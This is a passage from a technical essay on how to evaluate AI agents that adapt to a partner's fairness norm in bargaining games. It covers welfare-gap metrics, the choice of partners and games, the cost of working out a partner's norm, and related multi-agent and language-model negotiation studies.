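| 3 to 5 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 to 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 3 to 5 | 60% | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 1 to 5 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 60% |

Widening the range halves the welfare gap because norms no longer clash in half the games. The room for improvement also halves, so the recovered share stays the same. If norms clash in a fraction g of the games and the agent resolves a fraction r of the clashes, the gap is g × r, the room for improvement is g, and the recovered share is r.

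The last two rows assume that the other 40% of partners also choose S when a is below 3, and that player 1 never coordinates with them when a is above 3. The second assumption is harsh, because at a = 4 a partner with the Nash norm would alternate between the concerts. A player who always chooses B would then match that partner half the time, for a score of 0.5.

A reader who compares welfare gaps from two studies could easily prefer the worse agent. The perfect adapter has a gap of 0.5 in the wide range, while the agent that fails with 40% of partners has a gap of 0.6 in the narrow range. The wide range also makes the gap harder to detect. If individual scores are equally noisy, measuring a gap half the size with the same relative precision takes about four times as many episodes.

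Games where the norms agree are still useful as controls, because an adaptive agent may change norms when it has no reason to, as may have happened in the Coin Game. Suppose an agent resolves every clash but loses 0.1 in games where the norms agree. It looks perfect if a is always between 3 and 5, because the norms clash in all of those games. If the range is widened to between 1 and 5, its average score is 0.95 and its recovered share falls to 90%.

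### Overlap between norm sets

Stastny and colleagues found that coordination in the concert game failed only when the two norm sets did not overlap. Overlap was a less reliable predictor in the asymmetric Coin Game, where one pair scored 0.92 without a shared norm and another scored only 0.69 with one.

In the Coin Game, the adaptive agents met only partners whose norms they could follow, so the results can't show how well the agents would do with a partner whose norm they couldn't follow.

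The chance that two agents share a norm depends heavily on how many norms each has. Suppose there are five possible norms, and each agent has a random set of them. An agent with two norms can match 40% of partners that have one norm and 70% of partners that have two. Two agents with three norms each always share at least one. An experimenter who pairs adaptive agents with each other will therefore find more overlap than one who pairs them with fixed-norm partners.

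### Hand-picked, random and systematic games

Stastny and colleagues picked their four games by hand. In games this simple, the experimenter knows which outcome each norm recommends and can attribute a failure to a mismatch between norms. But the experimenter also decides how often the norms conflict. With a payoff of 2.5 instead of 4, the concert game would still have been a bargaining problem, but the utilitarian and egalitarian agents would have favored the same outcome.

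When payoffs are random, the designer doesn't choose the individual games. In their chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues gave people, language models and Bayesian agents the same randomised endowments, so no group could do better just by drawing easier games. But the designer still chooses the distribution. In the illustration above, one range of a produces twice the welfare gap of the other, though both are random.

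A third approach is to test every game of a certain type. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2012), in *Comparative Evaluation of Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, did this for five learning algorithms whose partners were also learning. They used all two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four possible outcomes without ties. There are 576 such payoff tables but only 78 distinct games, because many tables differ only in the order of the rows, columns or players. The players have the same favorite outcome in 21 of these games and different favorites in the other 57. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also tested 500 random three-player games, and rotated the agents through every player position.

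| Games | Pareto-optimal outcomes, lowest algorithm | Pareto-optimal outcomes, highest algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 21 two-player games with a shared favorite | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| 57 two-player games without one | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| 500 random three-player games | 67.6% | 74.2% |

The rate differed by less than 7 percentage points between algorithms within each set, but was about 20 points lower in the second set than in the first. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that no algorithm was clearly best. In the 57 games without a shared favorite, the algorithm that reached the most Pareto-optimal outcomes also reached the fewest equilibria.

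The number of players also affects the mix of games. Two players who rank four outcomes at random share a favorite in a quarter of games. Three players who rank eight outcomes at random share one in only 1 of 64 games, and 98% of the random three-player games did lack a shared favorite. Some of the difference between the second and third rows could therefore come from the extra player rather than the kind of conflict.

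The list of 78 games is complete, but it is a poor test of norm adaptation because rankings omit the size of the payoffs. The concert game, for example, has the same rankings at a = 2.5, where the norms agree, and at a = 4, where they don't. If the ranks from 1 to 4 serve as payoffs, every one of the 78 games has an outcome with both the largest sum and the largest minimum. The norms come closest to disagreeing in games that contain (4, 2) and (3, 3), which are equally good under the utilitarian norm, while (3, 3) is better under the egalitarian norm. With these payoffs, the two norms could conflict only if the players mixed outcomes.

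A systematic test of norm adaptation should therefore vary the size of the payoffs, for example by running the concert game at a = 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) uses a related design, testing more than 30 language models in over 5,000 games. It varies the degree of competition in three negotiation games: dividing items, bargaining over treaties and setting a shared budget. But the concert game at a = 2.5 shows that competition and normative disagreement are different, so an experimenter would need to vary them separately.

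### Giving every partner equal weight

The simplest way to combine results from several partners is to weight them equally, but the average then depends on which agents happen to be in the pool.

The published Coin Game scores show how much the mix of partners can matter. Making a utilitarian player 1 adaptive raises the score by 0.03 if player 2 is utilitarian and by 0.79 if player 2 is inequity-averse. The average gain would be 0.41 if the two kinds of partner were equally common, 0.11 if 90% were utilitarian, and 0.71 if 90% were inequity-averse. An experimenter who started with one partner of each kind and added eight near-copies of the utilitarian one would lower the average gain from 0.41 to about 0.11 without changing the adaptive agent.

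Many language models are near-copies of each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which players must make matching choices without communicating. Models from the same family coordinated much better with each other because their answers varied less. A pool drawn mostly from one family would therefore contain fewer mismatches to resolve. Averaging results within each family and then across families reduces this problem but doesn't make the weights realistic.

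### Partners the designers have not seen

Designers may also tune an adaptive agent to the partners in the test. They might give it exactly the norms those partners use, or have it try the most common one first. Experimenters can guard against this by withholding some partners until the agent is finished.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that worked this way. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which a language model, as game master, decides the results of agents' actions. In 2024, 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of situation, including haggling over prices, choosing a pub with friends and negotiating an alliance between villages. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

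During development, the teams could test their agents in public scenarios. The organisers then scored the finished agents in 14 new scenarios with unfamiliar partners. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the tested agent made up most of the group. In "visitor" scenarios, a lone tested agent joined a group of other agents, some stubborn and others willing to cooperate under certain conditions. The visitor format matches norm adaptation more closely because the newcomer has to recognise and follow the group's conventions.

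The agents' average score was 0.426, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, though they came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five agents clearly outperformed a simple baseline agent that the organisers call rational. Negotiation, persuasion and following conventions each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Several teams reported that their agents had scored much higher during development, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have been overfitted to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 9B is far weaker than current models, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now, but the drop from the development scores shows why the partners in the final test should be new.

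Concordia can't measure normative disagreement directly. Its protocol divides strategies in advance into cooperative and non-cooperative ones, which avoids comparing one player's welfare with another's. The protocol would count both a utilitarian agent and an egalitarian agent as cooperative, and it has no category for cooperative agents that want different outcomes.

To test norm adaptation, an experimenter should hold back two kinds of partner and report the results for each separately. The first is a new agent that follows a familiar norm, which tests whether the adaptive agent can recognise that norm in unfamiliar behavior. The second is a partner whose norm is outside the adaptive agent's norm set, which tests how the agent responds when none of its norms fit. If the agent fails only with the second kind, adding norms may help, but if it fails with the first, it needs to recognise familiar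 norms better.

### Recorded human choices

If an agent will negotiate with people, the most relevant norms are the ones people follow. Aharon and colleagues scored two open-weight models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, against the recorded choices of 93 university students in the Bargaining Table game.

Each player has a square on a 9 × 9 board that also contains several discs of different values. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. Any agreed division is an equilibrium, because deviating from it only brings a penalty. With five discs, there are 32 such divisions, and the players have to arrive at the same one. A natural norm is to give each disc to the nearer player, while a greedy player claims them all.

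The table shows average payoffs with three versions of the prompt. The totals are sums of the published averages.

| Model | Instruction | Human's payoff | Model's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | None | 18.81 | 28.47 | 47.28 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Maximise the total | 18.10 | 29.93 | 48.03 |
| GPT-oss-20B | Maximise your own payoff | 15.00 | 25.25 | 40.25 |
| GPT-oss-120B | None | 32.03 | 28.53 | 60.56 |
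| GPT-oss-120B | Maximise the total | 32.89 | 29.10 | 61.99 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Maximise your own payoff | 31.51 | 27.32 | 58.83 |

Without an added instruction, the two models earned almost the same, but the human's payoff was 70% higher with the larger model. Recording only the model's payoff would have missed nearly all of the difference. GPT-oss-120B performed about as well as a simple script that assigns each disc to the nearest player. Telling either model to maximise its own payoff reduced that payoff, and more reasoning didn't reliably improve the results.

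Recorded choices weight each human norm by how often it occurs in the sample. They are easy to reuse, and every agent faces the same partners. But these partners were students from one study, and a recording can't respond to what the agent does. The models played each game as a single round, so they had no earlier behavior to adapt to. The experiment measures how well a model's default norm fits what people do, so it is a good source of realistic baselines. To test adaptation, an experimenter could show the agent a person's choices in some of the games and score the agent on the rest.

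### Partners chosen by equilibrium

If owners can choose which agents to deploy, they tend to abandon agents that do badly. An experimenter can account for this by weighting partners according to an equilibrium, a mixture of agents in which no owner would gain by switching to a different agent.

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, applied this approach to language models that negotiate how to divide a set of items. They tested nine variants of language models alongside simple scripts and agents trained by reinforcement learning. The method treats each agent as a strategy that an owner could pick. The researchers estimated how each agent performs against the others, built a "meta-game" from the results, and solved it for its equilibria. They then evaluated the agents in the context of those equilibria with three measures:

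- regret, meaning how much an owner loses by deploying this agent instead of the best available one
- welfare, which measures how much value the two sides obtain together
- envy-freeness, which asks whether each side likes its own share at least as much as the other's

The last two measures can conflict. Suppose one side values two items at 6 and 4, and the other values them at 2 and 3. Giving both items to the first side produces the largest total, 10, but the other side would envy it. Giving each side its favorite item leaves no envy but produces a total of only 9. If the second side valued its favorite at 5 instead of 3, this split would produce 11 and be best on both measures. The valuations therefore determine how often standards of fairness conflict, as the range of a does in the concert game.

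OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best combination of welfare and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid script called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Prompts with more strategic guidance reduced obvious mistakes. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the ranking is out of date, but the result for Tough is a good reason to include a stubborn partner in any test. Such a partner may not follow any defensible norm, and an adaptive agent that gives in to reach agreement with it has not resolved a disagreement about fairness. Results with stubborn partners therefore belong in a separate category.

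Smithline and colleagues measured the uncertainty in their estimates by bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and repeating the analysis each time. This is particularly important for equilibrium weights, since a small change in one estimated payoff can change which agents appear in the mixture.

A game can also have several equilibria, as the original concert game illustrates. Suppose each owner can deploy a utilitarian, an egalitarian or an adaptive agent, the agents announce their norms before play, and the payoffs are those given earlier. The next table compares a utilitarian player 1 with an adaptive one for four mixtures of partners.

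| Player 2's agents | Total payoff, utilitarian player 1 | Total payoff, adaptive player 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 3.33 | 4.50 | 1.17 |
| Equilibrium: all utilitarian | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| Equilibrium: one third egalitarian, two thirds adaptive | 3.33 | 4.33 | 1.00 |
| Equilibrium: all egalitarian | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The gain from adaptation ranges from 0 to 4 depending on the equilibrium, so a study that uses equilibrium weights should report every equilibrium it finds. In the mixed equilibrium, a third of player 1's agents are utilitarian and the rest are adaptive. Both kinds earn player 1 an average of 2.67, since otherwise player 1 would use only the better one. A study that measured only player 1's payoff would therefore find no benefit from adaptation, although the total payoff rises by one point.

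Equilibrium weights are most useful for predicting which agents will remain in use once owners have had time to compare them. They are less useful when companies deploy agents without coordinating first. In that case, a plausible range of partner mixtures is more informative than a single equilibrium.

### Reporting results by degree of disagreement

Because the average depends heavily on the games and partners, experimenters should report results by degree of normative disagreement before combining them. Stastny and colleagues suggest describing this degree by the difference between the highest utilitarian welfare and the highest egalitarian welfare that a game allows. But this difference isn't zero when the norms agree. In the concert game at a = 2.5, the highest sum is 4 and the highest minimum is 2, so the difference is 2 even though S is best under both norms. Doubling every payoff would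 also double the difference.

A better measure is how far each norm's preferred outcome falls short by the other norm's standard.

| Value of a | Difference in highest welfare | Shortfall of the egalitarian choice on the sum | Shortfall of the utilitarian choice on the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 2.5 | 11% | 50% |
| 4 | 3 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 33% | 50% |

These shortfalls are zero when the norms agree, and they don't change if the experimenter multiplies all payoffs by the same number. They measure how much the norms differ over the best outcome, not how much a mismatched pair loses. At a = 3.1, a utilitarian agent gives up only 2% of the sum by accepting S, but a mismatched pair still loses everything. The fixed-norm baseline for each game measures that loss, so it belongs next to the shortfalls.

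Within each level of disagreement, experimenters should split the results again by whether the partner shares the agent's original norm, follows another norm in the agent's set, or follows a norm outside it. Readers can then weight the results by how common they expect each kind of partner to be. For example, the agent that gains 1 when norms clash and loses 0.1 when they agree has an average gain of 0.45 if clashes occur in half of all negotiations, but only 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01 if they occur in one in ten.

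## Counting the cost of working out the partner's norm

An adaptive agent that ends up with a compatible norm may already have lost much of the welfare at stake. The inference period is the run of rounds before its norm matches its partner's. Working out the norm can cost welfare in four ways:

- **Failed rounds.** In the concert game, every mismatched round pays both players nothing.
- **Delay.** A late agreement can be worth less than an early one on the same terms.
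- **Mistaken punishment.** An agent that takes a different norm for cheating will punish its partner, which adds further bad rounds.
- **Needless switching.** An agent may change its norm even though its partner already agrees with it.

### A simple model of the search

Suppose an agent has K norms, and exactly one matches a partner that never changes. The agent draws a norm uniformly at random and follows it for a test window of L rounds. If the norm matches, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it draws again from all K norms, including the one it has just tried. Mismatched rounds yield no welfare, and matched rounds yield full welfare. The amTFT(W) agents of Stastny and colleagues also redraw uniformly, but the fixed test window is an assumption added here.

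Each draw succeeds with probability p = 1/K, so the chance of exactly j wrong windows is (1 − p)^j × p. The average number of wrong windows is (1 − p)/p = K − 1. With four norms and five-round windows, the agent loses 15 rounds on average.

The share of welfare this costs depends on how much the later rounds are worth. Suppose each round counts γ times as much as the one before, and the game has no fixed end. After j wrong windows, full welfare starts jL rounds late, which multiplies its value by γ^(jL). Averaging over all possible values of j gives the share of full welfare that the agent keeps:

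share kept = p / (1 − γ^L (1 − p)).

For a game of T equally important rounds, let n = T/L be the number of windows. The chance that the agent is still mismatched in window k is (1 − p)^k. Adding these chances over all n windows and dividing by n gives the share lost, so

share kept = 1 − (K − 1)(1 − (1 − p)^n) / n.

The table works out both formulas. Its last column uses γ = 0.96, the discount factor in most of the 2021 experiments.

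| Norms (K) | Window (L) | Kept over 20 rounds | Kept over 200 rounds | Kept with γ = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 2 | 5 | 77% | 97.5% | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 85% | 98.5% | 89% |
| 4 | 5 | 49% | 92.5% | 64% |
| 8 | 5 | 28% | 83% | 44% |

The 2021 concert game resembles the first row, because the adaptive agents had two norms, one round was enough to reveal a mismatch, and episodes lasted 20 rounds. Searching for the partner's norm therefore loses little welfare. An agent that had four norms and needed five rounds to detect a mismatch would lose half the welfare in an episode of the same length.

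Scoring only the rounds after the norms match would give 100% in every row. With four norms and five-round windows, it would also leave out the 32% of 20-round episodes in which the agent never finds a match, since those episodes have no rounds to score.

In some games, mismatched rounds still yield a fraction m of full welfare, so the loss is 1 − m times what it would be if they yielded nothing. This matters in the asymmetric Coin Game, where one mismatched pair scored 0.12 and the other 0.92.

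### When the agent misreads its partner

The model assumes that the agent always judges a window correctly and never punishes. If each wrong window instead set off five rounds of punishment before the agent redrew, a failed attempt with a five-round window would take ten rounds. With four norms, the share kept over 200 rounds would fall from 92.5% to 85%.

Needless switching does more lasting damage than the first search. Suppose that in each window, an agent whose norm matches its partner's has probability f of wrongly detecting a mismatch, and then redraws its norm uniformly. In the long run, the norms match in a fraction 1 / (1 + f(K − 1)) of windows. With four norms and an error rate of 5%, that is 87%. The welfare lost in the first search becomes negligible in a long game, but the norms remain mismatched in 13% of windows for as long as the agent keeps testing. Longer windows give the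 agent more evidence and should reduce such errors, but they also increase the welfare lost to each wrong guess.

Two utilitarian agents in the Coin Game scored 0.82, but only 0.69 once player 2 became adaptive. If matched play scores 0.82 and mismatched play 0.12, a rough calculation suggests the adaptive pair was mismatched about 19% of the time. The cause could be a slow first search, which would lose points early in the episode, or needless switching, which would lose them throughout, but a single average isn't enough to tell which.

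### Faster ways to search

Uniform redrawing wastes time on norms that have already failed. If the partner is fixed and the test is reliable, the agent can try each norm once in random order. The average number of wrong windows then falls from K − 1 to (K − 1)/2, and the maximum is K − 1. With four norms and five-round windows, the agent keeps 62.5% of welfare over 20 rounds instead of 49%. But if it wrongly rejects the right norm, it will not return to that norm until it has tried all the others.

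Trying each norm once works less well when both agents do it. If two adaptive agents go through the same four norms, each in its own random order, they have a 37.5% chance of not matching in any of the first four windows. If both redraw independently in each window instead, the chance is 32%. Two agents that redraw independently from the same K norms match with probability 1/K in each window, so on average they take as long to match as one such agent with a fixed partner.

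Partial overlap makes the search much slower. If each agent has four norms but they share only one, both must draw it in the same window, which has a probability of 1/16. On average they fail in 15 windows before they match, which takes 75 rounds if each window lasts five. They keep 15% of welfare over 20 rounds and 65% over 200. Overlap was enough in the 2021 concert game, but it would not be with larger sets and short episodes.

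Agents can do better if they can tell which norm the partner followed, not just that it differed from their own. Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, studied two players who must pick the same one of m options without communicating. Under their wait-or-move rule, each player starts with a random choice. If the choices differ, each player then picks either its own first choice (waiting) or its partner's (moving) with equal probability, until they match.

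The expected time follows in two steps. The players match in the first round with probability 1/m. If they don't, they match in each later round with probability ½, because one must wait while the other moves. That takes two more rounds on average, for a total of three. The overall average is therefore

(1/m) × 1 + (1 − 1/m) × 3 = 3 − 2/m,

which stays below three rounds however many options there are. With ten options the average is 2.8 rounds, compared with ten for uniform redrawing.

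Kuusisto and Rönnholm prove that no rule has a lower average when there are six or more options. With three or five, the players do better by avoiding options that either has already tried. With three options, two players who chose differently in the first round can both choose the remaining one in the second. This method guarantees a match for any odd number of options, but no rule can guarantee one for an even number.

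The result assumes that the options are interchangeable, that both players win or lose together, and that both use the same rule. A bargaining problem violates the second assumption and usually the first, since each player may prefer its own norm and want the other to switch. If each waits for the other 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of rounds, and the average time to match after a first mismatch rises from two rounds to 5.6.

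The table compares four rules for agents with the same four norms. The figures are illustrations and assume that agents read their partners correctly.

| Rule | What the agent must detect | Average wrong windows, fixed partner | If both agents use the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraw uniformly | A mismatch | 3 | 3 wrong windows on average |
| Try each norm once | A mismatch | 1.5 | 37.5% of pairs miss each other in the first pass |
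| Wait or move | The partner's first norm | 1.5 | 1.5 wrong windows on average |
| Copy the partner's last norm | The partner's last norm | 0.75 | 75% of pairs swap norms forever |

Copying is the fastest rule with a fixed partner but the worst when both agents copy. An experiment that pairs adaptive agents only with fixed-norm partners would therefore favor a rule that fails once other companies adopt it.

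Stastny and colleagues suggest drawing the likelier norms more often, which helps mainly in short games. Suppose 70% of partners follow one norm and 10% follow each of three others. If the agent draws norms in those proportions, it finds the common norm quickly but goes through nine wrong windows on average before it finds a rare one. The average across all partners is three, the same as for uniform redrawing, but 52% of pairs match at once instead of 25%. Trying each norm once, starting with the most common, averages only 0.6 wrong windows.

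All these rules assume that the partner's strategy stays fixed. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent for partners that may change strategy during an episode. It groups the strategies from its training into types and keeps a weight for each type. The weights follow a "fixed-share" rule, which lets a type that has fitted badly regain weight quickly if the partner switches to it. With an entirely new kind of partner, the agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best response to the most similar type from training.

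### Why no learner can succeed with every partner

If the partner is also adapting, the search has no general guarantee of ending well. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* using regret, the difference between what the learner earns per round in the long run and what it would have earned by following the best of a given list of strategies from the start, allowing for how the partner would have reacted differently. Uniform redrawing has vanishing regret when the partner is fixed and follows one of the agent's norms, because an average loss of L(K − 1) rounds becomes negligible in an endless game.

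If partners never forgive, failure is easy to prove. Suppose one possible partner retaliates forever unless the learner starts with option 1, and another does so unless it starts with option 2. No first move is safe with both. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners. With such a partner, a learner that commits to one of the listed strategies will eventually earn that strategy's usual average, whatever has happened so far.

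Their proof uses a game with N options in which the learner earns 1 if the players' choices match and 0 otherwise. It constructs a partner that knows the learner's algorithm and exploits one of two weaknesses.

Some learners eventually settle on one option. The partner can work out a time by which such a learner will almost certainly have settled if it sees only random play. The partner plays randomly until then. Afterwards, it rewards one option by playing that option whenever the learner has just chosen it, and otherwise keeps playing randomly. The rewarded option is the one the learner is least likely to have settled on. The learner usually ends up with 1/N per round, although the rewarded option would have earned it 1.

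Other learners never stop switching. The partner predicts how long such a learner will stay with its current option, plays randomly for that long, and starts to match only if the learner stays longer. The learner almost always switches before then, so it sees only random play, even though it would have done better by staying longer with any option.

A learner might also decide at random whether to settle or to keep exploring. Combining the two strategies gives a partner that works against every learner, with a regret of at least

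½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as the partner's designer likes. The bound is about 0.125 with four options and approaches 0.5 as the number of options grows.

The theorem covers a worst case under strong assumptions. The game never ends and has at least three options, and the partner is built to defeat the learner's particular algorithm. For learners that may either settle or explore forever, the partner's strategy might be uncomputable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some program could succeed with every forgiving partner that is itself a program. Ordinary negotiators are unlikely to behave like the partner in the proof, but the theorem means that good results with one set of adaptive partners don't prove that an agent will cope with all of them.

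*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) identifies extra assumptions that make vanishing regret possible. The comparison strategy must not change too quickly, and neither it nor the opponents may have perfect memory. Limiting the opponent's memory to the last round is not enough, because a player can use its own moves to carry older information forward. The paper therefore assumes that the influence of past events fades exponentially, so the opponent can't punish the learner forever for one early mistake.

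If opponents also change their strategies slowly, one of the paper's algorithms can bring average regret below any chosen level ε. The number of rounds needed to guarantee this grows as 1/ε⁴ for a given total change in strategies, so halving the permitted regret takes 16 times as many rounds. The algorithm may do better in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for a negotiation that lasts 20 rounds.

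### Learning norms by watching others

An agent could do some of its inference before negotiating by observing how its future partners deal with each other. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) analyses how much observation this takes. It assumes that members of a population respond sensibly to anyone they meet and cooperate efficiently with each other.

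These assumptions alone don't enable an outsider to join in. The members may use their first k moves as a handshake to signal what they want, and an outsider who gets the handshake wrong can lose their cooperation. With N actions, there are N^(2k) possible openings, which over five rounds is 1,024 for two actions and more than a million for four. An outsider must have seen most of them to be reasonably safe.

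Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent imitate the population only during the opening, until play is close to an efficient outcome. It then commits to a strategy chosen so that the partner's best response leaves the partner about as well off as before. The agent needs much less data because it doesn't have to imitate the whole game. For example, with two actions, the main term in their bound is 4,096 for a five-round opening and about 4.4 trillion for all 20 rounds. But the guarantee covers only the partner's payoff, and the paper contains no experiments.

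*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* tests learning by observation. A newcomer joined three experienced agents in a simulated world where they gathered apples, cleaned a river and paid each other for work. The newcomer considered 68 possible norms, five of which the others followed. After each observation, it raised the probability it gave to norms that made the others' actions more likely and lowered the probability of the rest. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that don't represent norms as explicit rules needed millions.

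The newcomer also came to believe in many norms that nobody followed. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. That is roughly equivalent to accepting four real norms and nine false ones. More observation didn't solve the problem. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the norms it had accepted were real, though it had found only 25% of the real norms.

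Some of the false norms were unintended regularities. The river never became very dirty because the others cleaned it, so the newcomer concluded that moving around while it was very dirty was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with real ones, and the method could not discount them because it judged each candidate separately. The newcomer also underestimated a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, giving it an average probability of only 0.4 because the farmer often had trouble catching up with the cleaner. A negotiator could similarly conclude that a partner has no norm when the partner has one but is bad at following it.

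In another experiment, older agents "died" and new ones had to learn the norms from those that remained. A ban on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but duties such as cleaning the river often disappeared even when they lived for 600, possibly because every ten steps the agents redrew the norms they would follow. They could therefore abandon a duty halfway through, leaving less evidence for others to learn from. Frequent redrawing could cause the same difficulty in bargaining, since a partner can't easily infer a norm that an agent follows only briefly.

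For bargaining, the main limitation is the assumption that everyone in the group follows the same norms. This assumption fails under normative disagreement, so the agent would need to see how its particular partner behaved in earlier deals. Watching uses up no bargaining rounds, but it still gives the adaptive agent extra information. A fair comparison gives the fixed-norm agent the same observations, or at least reports how many the adaptive agent needed.

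### The price of delay between language models

Language models rarely fail to agree, so delay may matter more than failed rounds. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured the loss from delay in 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each round of delay multiplied a deal's value to each side by a discount factor between 0.4 and 0.9, and both sides knew both factors.

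In the core set of 2,160 negotiations, where each of nine models played against itself, 98.9% ended in agreement. The contracts captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus before discounting. But the models took 2.98 rounds on average, while the theoretical equilibrium for this game takes 1.25. Discounting removed 21% to 34% of the maximum surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were.

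| Agents | Average rounds | Surplus before discounting | Surplus after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier models | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Theoretical equilibrium | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

The flagship models found better contracts than the baseline models but took longer, and discounting cancelled their advantage. Discounting changed the ranking of individual models even more. Qwen3-Max and Gemini 2.5 Flash both captured 98.7% before discounting. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 2.45 rounds and kept 79.3% after discounting, while Qwen3-Max took 3.75 rounds and kept 50.8%. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, but discounting would affect any comparison between a quick agent and a thorough one.

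The study doesn't show how much of the delay came from working out the other side's norm, because the models were also haggling over the surplus and dealing with the buyer's private information. The discount factors were part of the instructions, and a round between two models takes only seconds, so the losses are best read as a test of what would happen if delay greatly reduced the value of a deal. A study of norm adaptation should therefore base its discount rate on a real loss from delay, such as an expiring offer or the fee for each model call, or report results for several rates.

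Extra computation can also replace extra rounds. When the experimenters let GPT-5.2 reason for longer before each move, it reached agreement sooner and kept more surplus after discounting, though surplus before discounting did not change significantly. An adaptive agent could also save rounds by reasoning longer in each one, so the comparison should include the computation it uses.

### A welfare curve and a break-even horizon

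The most informative way to report the welfare lost while working out the partner's norm is a curve of average welfare in each round, from the first round on, including episodes that never reach a match. Readers can then average the curve over any number of rounds they care about. In the model with four norms and five-round windows, average welfare is 25% of the maximum in rounds 1 to 5, then 44%, 58% and 68% in the next three windows. It first passes 90% in rounds 41 to 45.

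Researchers who study teamwork already report results like this. *CooT* (2025) tested an agent with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and plotted its score over 50 episodes. Most of the improvement came in the first 15. The study also had partners change their style of play and counted how many episodes the agent took to score as well as it would have if they had played that way from the start. An experimenter could test norm adaptation the same way, by having a partner change its norm halfway through.

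The curve also gives a single measure of the loss from working out the partner's norm. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023), a study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, uses "adaptation regret", which adds up the differences between the agent's score in each episode and the best score possible with that partner. It warns against using a perfect score of 25 in place of the best possible score, because a few partners that are hard to play with would then dominate the total. The equivalent for bargaining is the area between the adaptive agent's curve and the curve of an agent told its partner's norm.

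A third curve, for the fixed-norm agent, shows how long a relationship must last before adaptation pays. Call this the break-even horizon. Let a be the adaptive agent's long-run welfare per round, b the fixed-norm agent's welfare per round, and D the total welfare that the adaptive agent loses during the inference period. Adaptation comes out ahead after about

D / (a − b) rounds.

Suppose 70% of partners already share the fixed-norm agent's norm, so b = 0.7. An adaptive agent that redraws uniformly among four norms in five-round windows has a = 1 and D = 15, so it breaks even after about 50 rounds. An exact calculation, which allows for pairs that are still searching at that point, gives 47. In a 20-round negotiation, the fixed-norm agent would do better.

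Starting with the common norm removes this disadvantage. If the adaptive agent never switches by mistake, it then does as well as the fixed-norm agent with the 70% of partners who share that norm, and can only gain with the rest. With an error rate of 5% per window, its long-run welfare falls to 0.87. If 90% of partners shared the fixed-norm agent's norm, the adaptive agent would never catch up, however long the game lasted.

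## Who receives the recovered welfare

Two players can share a gain in joint welfare, or one of them can take nearly all of it. Suppose two agents with mismatched norms in the concert game start at (0, 0). If one becomes adaptive and the other keeps its norm, the pair ends at the outcome that follows from the second agent's norm.

| Adaptive player | Fixed-norm partner | Payoffs | Player 1's payoff as a share of its best | Player 2's payoff as a share of its best |
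|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Player 2, egalitarian | 2, 2 | 50% | 100% |
| Player 2 | Player 1, utilitarian | 4, 1 | 100% | 50% |

Both players do better than (0, 0) in either case, but the fixed-norm partner gets its best possible payoff and the adaptive player gets half of its best. An adaptive player does better if its partner's norm favors it. For example, if player 2 is utilitarian and insists on B, an adaptive player 1 receives 4.

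Both rows have a NormalizedScore of 1, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. In the asymmetric Coin Game, making player 1 adaptive raised the score of one mismatched pair from 0.12 to 0.91, but very different divisions of the gain could produce that same score.

Negotiations between language models can also be efficient overall but bad for one side. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest group of models captured 91% of the available surplus before discounting, yet 19.2% of their negotiations ended in a contract that lost one party money. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that more capable models increased joint efficiency but also took more of the surplus from weaker partners.

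### Why a flexible agent can be exploited

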